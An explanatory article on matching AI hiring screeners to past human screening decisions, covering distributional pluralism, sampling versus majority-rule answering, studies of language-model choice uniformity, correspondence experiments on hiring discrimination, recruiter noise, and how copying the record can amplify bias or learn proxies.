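# Matching AI hiring screens to past human decisions, and the bias this can reproduce

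## What does it mean to match an AI screener to past human choices?

An AI screener is software that reads a job application and decides, or recommends to a recruiter, whether the applicant goes on to the next stage. It is mostly used early in hiring, when there are the most applications and the least time for each. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey by Fuller and colleagues in which 94% of employers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of the field, describes how large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have been used alongside the older ranking software since 2023.

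Anyone setting up an AI screener needs a standard for its answers. Most personnel departments already have one in their records of past applications and the decisions human screeners made on them. An employer can tune the AI screener until it gives each answer as often as the human screeners did. But human hiring decisions contain discrimination and a good deal of inconsistency, and a screener that closely matches them may reproduce both.

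### One application, three rules

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a very simple screening task. Their prompt gives a language model the firm, title, location and date of a real US job posting, followed by one fictitious candidate profile. The model must act as a hiring manager and reply with a single word, "yes" for a phone screen or "no" for none. This is a forced choice, meaning that the respondent must pick one of a few fixed options. The model cannot answer "maybe", ask for a reference or note a reservation. Below, the two options are called "advance" and "reject".

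Suppose an employer receives an application for an entry-level coordinator job, and its recruiters have already judged 100 applications much like it, advancing 30 and rejecting 70. A model could use that history in three ways.

Under the sampling rule, the model picks its answer at random, with the same frequencies as the recruiters. This applicant therefore has a 30% chance of advancing, and about thirty of every hundred such applicants advance. Under the majority rule, the model always gives the answer most recruiters gave, so it rejects all hundred. The remaining option is to predict how well the applicant would do the job and advance anyone whose predicted performance is good enough, in which case the recruiters' 30/70 split doesn't directly affect the answer.

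Applying the majority rule literally would be drastic at the Fortune 500 firm that Li and colleagues studied, which rejects 95% of applicants at the first resume review. The screener would accept only the kinds of applicant whom recruiters had let through more than half the time. An employer would more likely rank applicants by their estimated chance of human approval and take the top few, which also removes luck from the decision.

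Data for predicting job performance is scarce. Li and colleagues had 88,666 applications, but performance ratings for only a small subset of the people hired. Their main models therefore predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, which still depends on the firm's judgment and on the applicant's decision to accept. They also built a model that imitated the recruiters' choice of whom to interview. Among applicants who were interviewed, this model's scores were almost unrelated to being hired, and the slight correlation was negative. Even the hiring outcomes were available only for applicants the recruiters had chosen to interview, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

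### Distributional pluralism

The sampling rule puts into practice a more general aim. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that population is. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) has the plainest gloss: if 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model generates that opinion 70% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, write the aim as a formula:

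$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

Here $x$ is the question, which for a screener means the job posting, the application and the instruction. $y$ is one possible answer, such as "advance", and $g$ is the reference population, the people whose decisions the model is to match, such as everyone who screened for this employer between 2022 and 2025. $P_H$ is the share of those people who give answer $y$ to question $x$, and $P_M$ is the probability that the model gives it. The vertical bar means "given". The sign between the two sides is "approximately equal" partly because the human share is an estimate. If 30 out of 100 decisions are "advance", the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

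In this formula, $g$ is a group of judges, although "group" in discussions of hiring usually means a group of applicants. An applicant's sex, race or age is part of $x$, to the extent that the application reveals it.

The definition is also harder to apply to hiring than to opinion polls. A pollster asks a thousand people the same question, but a hiring record typically holds only one screener's decision on each application, so the human share has to come from pooling applications that somebody considers similar. A 30% rate among a hundred applicants could mean that recruiters would have split 30 to 70 on each one, or that they would have agreed on thirty strong applicants and seventy weak ones and the pooling hid the difference. Picking applicants at random at that rate would reproduce the recruiters' behavior in the first case, but in the second it would ignore a distinction they could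 all see.

A common measure of how far a model is from its target is total variation distance. For human shares $P$ and model shares $Q$ it is

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

that is, half the sum of the gaps over all possible answers. Zero means a perfect match and one means no overlap at all. If recruiters advance 30% and reject 70%, while the model advances 10% and rejects 90%, the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. With only two options it always equals the gap between the two advance rates. The sampling rule scores 0. The majority rule, which never advances this kind of applicant, scores ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30, exactly the share of humans in the minority. So a model can side with most recruiters in every single case and still count as badly matched, and most badly where recruiters divide almost evenly.

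A model can also score well overall while misrepresenting each group. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that swaps these two rates still produces an even split overall, so its total distance is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6. This could happen at a company where two departments have opposite screening habits. The survey therefore separates the objective (what the model should do with human disagreement) from the human reference (whose judgments define success). A vendor's claim that its screener matches human decisions is incomplete until the vendor specifies both.

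Sorensen and colleagues describe two other kinds of pluralism, which fit a one-word verdict less closely. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the range of views that a public finds acceptable, gives all the reasonable answers in a single response, which is impossible when it must choose one word. A steerable model adopts a given perspective on request, such as that of a ward manager hiring nurses. A screener could do this faithfully and still return the same verdict every time, however many ward managers would have disagreed.

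### Why anyone wants the match

Much of the demand for models that match the distribution of human answers comes from research. Social scientists use language models to try out surveys and simulate economic games, and a simulated public is of little use if all its members agree. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the example of forecasting a Californian ballot measure without extensive polling, where the user wants to know how voters are split.

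A second motive is respect for disagreement. Developers commonly train a model on human ratings of its answers, as though there were one best answer for everybody. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) argues that this collapses disagreement into the majority signal, so minority views lose weight. It proposes learning a set of scoring functions in which the share that prefers one response over another equals the share of human raters who did. Sorensen and colleagues worry that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, a concern that applies readily to employment. An applicant whom three recruiters in ten would have advanced will probably get an interview after a dozen applications, but may never get one if all dozen employers run the same majority-rule screener.

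An AI model does not automatically match human choices. Sorensen and colleagues compared several older models before and after training to follow instructions and human preferences. On survey questions, the distance between the answers of Meta's Llama 2 13B and those of Americans rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after this training (measured by Jensen–Shannon distance, where zero is a perfect match). The distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons.

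Training on human shares can pull a model back, and the mathematics is short. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is for two options

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

where $p$ is the human share for "advance" and $q$ the model's probability of it. The penalty is smallest when $q = p$. A model that learns well from a 30/70 record will therefore end up near 30%, even if it only ever sees individual verdicts. What happens next depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. At temperature one the model answers "advance" about 30% of the time, which is the sampling rule. At temperature zero, the setting that Gao and colleagues used, it always gives the likelier answer, which turns the same trained model into a majority-rule screener. An employer could switch from one rule to the other without noticing that it had made a decision.

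Jo tried this kind of training on a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with 1,506 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. On questions the model had not seen in training, its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This measure also accounts for how far misplaced answers are from the human ones on the answer scale. Adjusting one temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17, because temperature can flatten or sharpen a model's preferences but cannot reorder them. Where the model leans towards "reject" and most humans chose "advance", a higher temperature moves the model towards an even split, and so somewhat closer to the humans, but cannot make it favour "advance". Jo calls the training's side effects unpredictable. For example, a model tuned on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its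 ability to write creatively.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models describe a group's spread of opinion more accurately than they reproduce it in their answers. An employer who wanted the sampling rule may therefore be able to get round the model's own answering habits by asking it for a percentage and using a random-number generator to make the draw.

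### The kidney-allocation study

Outside hiring, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) directly compared how often humans and language models chose each option in forced choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, they asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The scenarios come from *Indecision Modeling* (2020), in which McElfresh and colleagues described each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Nine of the 14 scenarios vary a single attribute. The other five combine attributes or set them against one another, as in the choice between a 90-year-old who does not drink and a 32-year-old who has two drinks a day. Each model answered all 14 scenarios 60 times, in the same order as the human participants, at temperature one.

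Across the scenarios, 17.31% of the human answers went to the patient whom the majority had passed over. For the eight models in the results table, the figure ranges from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B in between. The table omits the ninth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025 and none is current, so these percentages don't describe today's models.

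These models nearly always gave the same answer to a given scenario, but it was not reliably the answer most people gave. For most of the models, the scenario-by-scenario figures in the study's appendix reproduce the table only if minority answers are those that differ from the model's own usual choice. A low minority share therefore shows only that a model is uniform, which is a separate fault from disagreeing with people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the least uniform of the eight, tended to pick the patient with fewer dependents where most people picked the one with more. Extra randomness did little to reduce the uniformity. At temperature two, GPT-4o still gave the same answer in all ten runs for 12 of the 14 scenarios.

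Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 14B and, again, Gemma 3 27B), continuing their training on a small set of examples. They used choices from 132 people, 40 each, training the models on the first 30 from each person, 3,960 in all, and testing them on the last ten. The models' accuracy in predicting a person's choice between two patients rose by 15 to 19 percentage points, in the best case from 58.03% to 76.67%. The weight they gave to drinking habits also moved much closer to the weight people gave. This is a real improvement for so little data, but a simple decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions fitted to the same choices, reached 77.56%.

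It was harder to teach the models when to hesitate. In another version of the task, people and models could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. None of the four models did so before fine-tuning. Afterwards they flipped coins often, but usually not in the same cases as the person. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

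Accuracy is a poor test of whether a model matches the frequencies of human choices. For the 30/70 applicant, a majority-rule model agrees with a randomly chosen recruiter 70% of the time. A sampling-rule model, which matches the frequencies exactly, agrees only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A developer who tunes for accuracy therefore pushes the model towards the majority rule. Dickerson and colleagues likewise write that capturing moral uncertainty may require training objectives that explicitly match the human distribution.

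### What the proponents concede, and three possible targets

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses of distributional pluralism. Because the model matches the proportions of answers in a population, it will often give a harmful answer if people often give it. They suggest that limiting answers to a window of reasonableness, as in Overton pluralism, might mitigate this. The method also requires choosing a population in advance, and for many questions there is no data on how often people give each answer. Finally, randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Their example is customer support, and hiring seems to need at least as much control.

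The window is a sensible fix for opinions, where a developer can remove a hateful reply and rescale the rest. It does little for a hiring screener that must choose between "advance" and "reject". Both are reasonable answers to most applications, and removing either one leaves no choice. The harm occurs when equally qualified people are rejected at different rates, which a developer can't detect by inspecting answers one at a time.

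So the question becomes what the screener should match, rather than how closely. Zhao and Wei caution against automatically treating agreement with humans as ground truth, because recruiters can disagree, criteria can be vague and judgments may reflect past inequities. Jo allows that the desired distribution may be the human one or a normative ideal such as fairness. Wu and Bodhwani ask developers to state openly whether they are estimating the human distribution or deliberately transforming it.

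An AI screener can be matched to one of three targets. The actual target is the decisions that human screeners made. The debiased target is those decisions adjusted to remove their estimated bias, where bias means a systematic difference in decisions between groups of applicants with equal relevant qualifications. The idealized target is the decisions people would make under specified better conditions, such as more time, more information or a chance to reflect.

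## How much bias and noise is in the record of human hiring decisions?

An employer's own records rarely show how much bias they contain. Suppose recruiters advanced 30% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants. Discrimination could produce this gap, but so could differences in experience or in the jobs each group applied for. To separate these causes, we would need to know what the recruiters would have decided if the same person had applied under a different name. Economists and sociologists test this by sending employers fictitious applications that are similar except for the applicant's name.

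### Experiments with fictitious applicants

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious applications to real job openings and count how often employers reply. Each application carries a signal of group membership, usually a name, which the researchers assign at random. Random assignment makes experience and schooling the same on average in both groups, so any difference in replies beyond sampling error is an effect of the name. Most later work is modeled on an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks (positive replies such as an interview invitation) than those with typically Black names.

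For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They aimed for 125 openings per company, each in a different county. Most openings received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. Sex, age, education and work history also varied at random. The researchers measured whether the employer tried to reach each applicant by phone, email or text within 30 days.

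Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for the other characteristics, the gap is 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17, so chance can't plausibly explain it. A gap of this size means about one fewer contact for every 48 applications sent under a Black name.

The gap that Kline and colleagues found between white and Black applicants is only 9% of the Black contact rate, much less than the older experiments led people to expect. This is partly because the same gap in points looks worse as a percentage when fewer applicants hear back. Two other US experiments they cite found gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points, hardly different from theirs, but contact rates were lower, so those gaps came to 23% and 17% of the Black contact rate. For an employer that wants to know how many applicants it wronged in past decisions,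 the gap in points is more useful than the percentage.

The racial gap also varies widely between companies. Its standard deviation across the 108 companies, a measure of how far a typical company lies from the average, is 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps account for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost.

Measuring this spread is harder than it sounds. Each company received fewer than 800 applications on average, which leaves a margin of error of roughly three points either way on its gap. The measured gaps would therefore differ between companies even if the true ones were identical. Kline and colleagues got round this by comparing the five waves in which they sent their applications. Write $\Delta_f$ for the lasting gap at firm $f$, and $e_{f1}$ and $e_{f2}$ for the luck in two of the waves. The measured gaps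 are then

$$\hat\Delta_{f1} = \Delta_f + e_{f1}, \qquad \hat\Delta_{f2} = \Delta_f + e_{f2}$$

Luck in one wave is unrelated to luck in another, so multiplying the two measurements and averaging over many repetitions cancels it out and leaves $\Delta_f^2$, the square of the lasting gap. The spread calculated this way is 1.7 points, close to the 1.9 from the main method, so the differences between companies are evidently stable over time.

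Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected only about one of the 23 to be a false alarm. Car dealers and repairers, general retailers and restaurants are overrepresented among them. Racial gaps were much smaller at companies that called applicants from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that the way a company organises hiring affects the gap. The data are consistent with each of the 108 companies studied either favouring white names or treating the two groups alike.

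Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but the gap between them varied across firms, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An employer that judged its own record by the national average could therefore miss a large gender bias.

A correspondence experiment measures only the first response to an application, not who would have got the job or at what salary. Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2020) found evidence of substantial further racial discrimination after the callback. These experiments also miss jobs that people find through friends and relatives, and applicants much stronger or weaker than the invented ones. A name might suggest social class as well as race, though Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in response between individual first names within each race and sex. The restriction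 to first responses matters less when studying AI screeners, since employers mostly use them at that stage.

### Other groups, countries and years

*The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) pooled 283 correspondence studies from several dozen countries, covering about 1.4 million applications. The common measure is the positive response ratio, the share of minority applicants who received a positive reply divided by the share of comparison applicants who did. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, the ratio is 23.0 / 25.1, or 0.92, so Black applicants received 8% fewer replies.

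Pooled estimates tend to exaggerate discrimination because journals prefer striking results. A small study has to find a large gap to reach statistical significance, and small studies that find nothing often stay unpublished. Lippens corrects for this by fitting a line that relates each study's estimate to its margin of error, then using the line to estimate what a precise study would find.

| Applicants | Difference in positive replies, simple pooling | Corrected for publication bias |
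|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern or North African | −41% | −37% |
| Older | −38% | −27% |
| Asian | −34% | −27% |
| With a physical disability | −33% | −21% |
| Black | −25% | −17% |
| With a mental disorder | −19% | −15% |
| Hispanic | −14% | −13% |
| Women | +7% | +6% |

The correction shrinks most of the penalties without removing them. Adjusting further for region, occupation and study design brings the figure for Black applicants to −11%, close to Kline and colleagues' result, and the figure for Asian applicants to −7%, which is no longer clearly different from zero. The penalty for Middle Eastern and North African applicants stays at −32%. For most of these groups, the pooling method changes the estimated size of the bias a good deal but not its direction.

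Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023) reports that rates of discrimination have changed little since the 1990s, with few exceptions. Lincoln Quillian and John Lee analysed 90 experiments with 174,000 applications in Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Discrimination fell in France, though from a very high level, and rose in the Netherlands. An employer therefore can't assume that improved attitudes have made its recent hiring decisions free of racial discrimination.

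The state of the economy may matter more than the decade. Employers can replace a rejected good applicant more easily when many others are waiting, so one would expect more discrimination when unemployment is high. Lippens finds this for older workers and for ethnic minorities in Western Europe. For these ethnic minorities, the positive response ratio falls by about 7% for every percentage point by which unemployment exceeds the level that would balance jobseekers and vacancies. The pattern does not appear for racial minorities in North America, and across all groups and countries the simple link with unemployment is too weak to distinguish from chance. Still, a record from a European recession may well contain more bias than one the same firm built during a boom.

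The small advantage for women in the table also needs to be broken down by race and occupation. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, combined 37 US experiments from 1990 to 2022, with 243,202 applications, and found no significant gender gap overall. The gap varied with the share of women in the occupation. In female-dominated jobs, white women received more callbacks than white men, but Black women had no such advantage over Black men. Kline and colleagues found a similar but small difference by race. A female name raised the contact rate of white applicants by 0.7 percentage points and lowered that of Black applicants by the same amount. Checking a hiring record for race and sex bias separately could miss these differences.

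Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe (2025) reviewed 69 hiring experiments on disability published since 1972 and found significant differences in callback rates, though the size of the effect varied widely. Cardiff University's *UK study exposes widespread hiring bias against disabled job applicants* (2024) describes one of the larger recent tests, which ran in five British cities from October 2022 to July 2023. The researchers sent applications from invented candidates for posts as accountants and financial accounts assistants. Some of the candidates mentioned using a wheelchair, which has no bearing on how well a person does either job. Their callback rate was 5.6 percentage points lower, a drop of 15%. Jusypenko (2026) registered a similar experiment, *Discrimination Against Persons with Disabilities in Recruitment*, which should provide newer figures from fieldwork between March and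 September 2026.

Bias also varies by type of job. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 US job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. In office and administrative jobs, the callback rate for Black men was 1.7 percentage points lower than for white men. In management jobs the gap was 5.1 points, so a Black man had to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a white man got from five. Callback rates in management for Black men, white women, Black women and Hispanic men were 18 to 28% lower than for white men. An employer that combines its clerical and managerial decisions in one record is mixing two quite different amounts of bias.

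### Dislike, inference and mistaken belief

Economists usually give two explanations for such gaps. In taste-based discrimination, employers dislike dealing with a group, or expect their customers or staff to dislike it, and will give up some profit to avoid it. In statistical discrimination, employers know too little about the individual and rely on what they believe about the group's average productivity. That belief may be accurate, or it may be wrong or outdated, as when an employer still judges women by the education women had forty years ago. Researchers increasingly treat mistaken belief as a separate explanation.

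Dislike of a group, inference from accurate group averages, and mistaken beliefs about a group all count as bias here, because they lead to different decisions about equally qualified people. Judging applicants by their group's average is unfair to those who are better than the average, even when it is accurate. Better information about each applicant should reduce discrimination based on inference, and correct statistics about the group should help with mistaken beliefs, but neither would do much about dislike.

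Callback counts alone don't show which explanation applies. *The “Big Two” in Hiring Discrimination* says these tests have been better at demonstrating discrimination than at separating employers' reasons for it. In *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates*, Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues (2024) say those reasons are hard to separate because researchers rarely observe how productive employers expect an applicant to be.

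Researchers can add information to applications at random and see whether the gap closes. The British experiment gave some applicants a favourable reference from a previous employer, or additional education and technical skills. IZA World of Labor's *Do productivity signals reduce disability-related hiring discrimination?* calls these productivity signals. If employers had merely been unsure whether wheelchair users could do the work, the signals should have narrowed the gap. They widened it instead, which the researchers take as a sign of dislike.

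Braun and colleagues got a different result for race and sex. They gave some applicants an internship in sales and client contact, and others skills in both programming and data analysis. In jobs where employers can screen applicants against checkable criteria, the internship narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and the skills narrowed it by 3.7. The gap in these jobs was initially only about two points, so the estimates imply that it closed completely, though they are too imprecise to rule out a smaller effect. In jobs where employers rely on subjective judgment, the credentials helped the other groups no more than they helped white men. The researchers assigned the credentials at random within each advertisement, so their effect on the gap is causal. The comparison between the two kinds of jobs is weaker evidence, because the jobs differ in many other ways.

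Braun and colleagues' explanation for this assumes only that employers judge some applicants less accurately than others, perhaps because they give those applicants less attention or are unfamiliar with their backgrounds. Employers need not dislike a group or believe it is less able. Suppose ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the employer's impressions contain random error with a variance of 0.5 for majority applicants and 1 for minority applicants. A sensible employer trusts a less reliable impression less and moves its estimate closer to the average, so the estimates for minority applicants cluster more tightly around 0. If the employer calls only people whose estimated ability is at least one standard deviation above the average, 11% of majority applicants and 8% of minority applicants qualify.

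The result depends on a high cutoff. If the employer called everyone estimated to be no more than one standard deviation *below* average, 92% of the minority would get a call, against 89% of the majority. Few employers can set the cutoff that low, and a firm that rejects 95% of its applicants sets it far higher.

In Braun and colleagues' own model, the additional error in assessing minority group $g$ is

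$$V_g - V_M = E^2 B\, \Delta_g$$

$V_g$ and $V_M$ are the variances of the error for the minority and the majority, $E$ is the share of the evaluation that rests on subjective judgment, $B$ is the error in subjective judgments of majority applicants, and $\Delta_g$ is the proportion by which that error is larger for the minority. When $E$ is zero, the difference between the two variances disappears, and doubling $E$ quadruples it. The model assumes that employers keep relying on impressions even when those impressions are unreliable, because the job seems to call for personal judgment. An employer who fully corrected for the unreliability would weaken the effect or even reverse it. But if the assumption holds, noise causes part of the bias in a hiring record.

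### Three kinds of noise

Noise here means variation in decisions about the same application for no relevant reason. It can come from differences in severity, when one recruiter advances 40% of a set of applications and another advances only 20% of the same set, or in taste, when two recruiters advance the same number of people but choose different ones. A single recruiter may also be inconsistent, rejecting an application on Friday that they would have advanced on Monday.

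A standard statistical model keeps these apart. Let $y_{ijt}$ be the score that recruiter $j$ gives to application $i$ on occasion $t$:

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how much better or worse than average the application looks to recruiters in general, $b_j$ is the recruiter's severity, $c_{ij}$ is the recruiter's particular taste for this application, and $e_{ijt}$ is the effect of the occasion, such as tiredness or an unusually good résumé just before. The model has no separate term for bias. If all the recruiters mark down the same names, their bias is part of $a_i$ and makes them agree more, so high agreement among recruiters is not evidence that they are fair.

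*Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?* (Lerner and Bergman, 2024) reports a rare direct measurement of recruiters' accuracy. Aline Lerner runs interviewing.io, a company that offers software engineers practice interviews, and Peter Bergman and two co-authors belong to the research group Learning Collider. They asked 76 technical recruiters to judge about 30 real résumés each, for a total of nearly 2,200 judgments. The recruiters said whether they would interview each candidate and estimated how likely the candidate was to pass a technical interview, with a bonus for accurate predictions. The researchers then compared these answers with the candidates' results in their first practice interview on interviewing.io.

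The recruiters said yes to 62% of the candidates and were right 55% of the time. Of the candidates they gave a 0 to 5% chance of passing, 47% passed, as did 64% of those they gave a 95 to 100% chance. With pass rates in that range, a recruiter who said yes to everybody might have been right about as often. But one practice interview is an unreliable measure of skill, so even a perfect judge of engineers would have been right well under 100% of the time.

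Accuracy matters less for the present question than agreement. Nearly 500 résumés went to more than one recruiter, and two randomly chosen recruiters gave the same verdict 64% of the time. This sounds better than it is. If each had said yes at random 62% of the time, they would still have agreed on 0.62² + 0.38², or 52.9%, of the résumés. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, takes out this chance component:

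$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.64 - 0.529}{1 - 0.529} \approx 0.24$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. With a sample of this size, the true value could lie anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.33.

The percentage predictions were noisier still. Two recruiters looking at the same résumé differed by 41 percentage points on average. The standard deviation of the predictions was 0.34 across different candidates and 0.32 for the same candidate. The variance for the same candidate was therefore 89% of the variance across candidates, which means only about a tenth of the variation in the predictions came from differences between candidates.

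Some of this disagreement probably comes from the set-up. The recruiters judged each candidate for a type of role, such as front-end engineer, not for a particular vacancy. They worked for different companies and agencies and may have pictured different jobs. Recruiters in a single department with a written job description would presumably agree more often. Software engineers may also be harder than most applicants to judge on paper.

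The recruiters did share a preference for famous employers. Candidates who had worked at a leading technology company were 35% more likely to get a yes. The recruiters most often cited a missing skill when they rejected someone, but the best predictor of rejection was the absence of a well-known company from the résumé. Recruiters' notes in hiring records may be an equally poor guide to how they decided. The recruiters in the study spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, and judgments that took longer than 45 seconds tended to be more accurate.

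They also favoured Black and Hispanic candidates, who were 21% more likely to get a yes after Lerner and Bergman adjusted for the other recorded characteristics. Race wasn't randomly assigned, as it is in a correspondence experiment, so the figure is less reliable. But the racial gap runs in the opposite direction to the one Kline and colleagues measured, so an employer can't assume it knows even the direction of the bias in its own record.

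The recruiters' predictions offer a clue to their motive that callbacks alone could not. Recruiters wanted to interview Black and Hispanic candidates more often, but apparently considered them no more or less likely to pass. Lerner and Bergman suspect that the recruiters were following their employers' diversity guidelines. Asking screeners for a prediction as well as a decision is a simple way to separate belief from preference, but few hiring records contain both.

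### Which disagreement is noise?

Disagreement between recruiters can be useful. A hospital may want one recruiter to look for clinical experience and another for patience with relatives. An employer has to know how much of the disagreement is useful in this way before it can decide whether its screener should preserve it.

Suppose two departments would each advance the same application 30% of the time. In the first, every recruiter is undecided and would advance it three times out of ten, depending on the day. In the second, 30% of the recruiters would always advance it and the rest never would. If two recruiters from the same department each review it once, they agree 58% of the time in either department, so the departments can't be told apart however many such pairs are compared. They can be told apart by having the same recruiter review the application twice, because a recruiter in the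 first department would repeat the earlier decision 58% of the time and one in the second would always repeat it.

Having recruiters score the same applications more than once separates lasting differences between them from luck, as repetition did for the companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment. In the model above, two scores that a recruiter gives the same application differ only in $e_{ijt}$, so the typical difference between them measures inconsistency. Each recruiter's average score over the same set of applications measures severity, and the remaining disagreement between recruiters is taste.

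Kickresume, a company that sells résumé-writing tools, tried this with six recruiters. Each recruiter judged the same 100 pairs of résumés and job advertisements, and kappa averaged 0.49, ranging from 0.34 to 0.66 between individual recruiters. That is about twice the agreement Lerner and Bergman found, perhaps because these recruiters had a specific advertisement to go by. Kickresume later showed the recruiters some of the pairs again without telling them. They reliably recognised unsuitable candidates, but only 40% of the candidates they considered suitable got a yes both times. Kickresume assumes the other 60% had an even chance of a yes each time, which would give a suitable candidate a 70% chance of a yes on any one reading.

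This evidence is weak because only six people took part, and Kickresume doesn't report how many pairs they saw twice or how much time passed between viewings. Still, the pattern is plausible. Recruiters probably waver over borderline candidates and judge clearly unqualified ones consistently. If so, an overall consistency rate would mostly reflect how many of the applicants were clearly unqualified.

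Even in a careful study, having recruiters judge the same applicants twice is an imperfect way to measure noise. If the second judgment comes too soon, recruiters remember their first answer and appear more consistent than they are. If it comes months later, the job or the competition may have changed, which may justify a different verdict. Repeated judgments also can't distinguish bias from a legitimate preference, because a recruiter who rejects every applicant over fifty is just as consistent as one who always prefers patient nurses.

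Having a recruiter judge the same evidence more than once isolates that recruiter's inconsistency, which nobody would defend as a point of view. To decide whether a lasting difference between recruiters is reasonable, an employer needs evidence from outside their judgments, which later job performance can sometimes provide. Braun and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman and colleagues (2018) of service firms that had introduced a job test, in which managers who overruled the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. On average these managers were adding error, though they may have believed they saw something the test had missed. Such a comparison works only where people agree on what a good hire is. If one recruiter values staff who stay and another values staff who bring in new ideas, length of service can't show which of them is right.

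Ordinary hiring records contain only one decision per application, so they reveal little about how recruiters differ in severity or taste, or how inconsistent each recruiter is. If the employer happened to assign applications to recruiters at random, differences in the share of applicants each recruiter advanced would reveal differences in severity. Even then, no statistical method could separate taste from inconsistency. To measure these separately, an employer has to collect new judgments by giving a sample of old applications to several recruiters, and to the same recruiters again a few weeks later.

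## What happens to bias and noise when a model copies the record?

In a hypothetical record of past hiring decisions, applicant groups A and B are the same size, and everyone in them is equally qualified. Recruiters advanced 60% of A and 45% of B. Since qualifications don't differ, the 15-point gap between the groups is bias, and the differences in outcome within each group are noise. The employer trains a model that learns both rates exactly.

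Under the sampling rule, the model advances 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B, so it reproduces the bias unchanged. It also reproduces the noise. If the model screens the same application from group A twice, the two decisions differ with probability 2 × 0.60 × 0.40, or 48%. For group B the figure is 2 × 0.45 × 0.55, or 49.5%, and for a coin flip it would be 50%.

Under the majority rule, the model advances everyone in A and nobody in B. This removes the noise, because each application gets the same answer every time, but the gap between the groups grows from 15 points to 100.

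That outcome occurs only when the recruiters advanced more than half of one group and less than half of the other. If they had advanced 80% of A and 65% of B, the majority rule would advance everybody and the gap would vanish, although the recruiters were just as biased. But few employers can interview everybody. Suppose the employer instead ranks applicants by their estimated chance of approval and interviews the top 72.5%, the same share that the recruiters advanced. All of A ranks first, and the remaining places go to 45% of B, which leaves a gap of 55 points.

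Real applicants differ in their qualifications, which reduces the effect. Suppose the recruiters' approval rates for A range evenly from 20% for the weakest applicants to 100% for the strongest, and are always 15 points lower for equally qualified members of B. The averages are still 60% and 45%, but the majority rule now advances about 63% of A and 44% of B, a gap of 19 points. If the rates for A instead range only from 40% to 80%, the gap is 37.5 points. A narrow range means the recruiters' verdicts depended little on qualifications and a lot on chance, so the majority rule enlarges a given bias most when the record is noisy.

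### Hiding the group

Suppose the employer deletes group membership from the applications, but 10% of A's applications and 50% of B's mention a certain sports club. The recruiters reacted to the group, not the club, but the club is a proxy, a feature that indicates group membership without stating it.

In an example with 100 applications from each group, 10 from A and 50 from B mention the club. Recruiters advanced 60% of those 10 and 45% of those 50, so the model learns an advancement rate of 47.5% for applications that mention the club. The same group rates give 54.6% for the other 140 applications, 90 from A and 50 from B. The model therefore learns to score applications lower for mentioning the club, although no recruiter did so.

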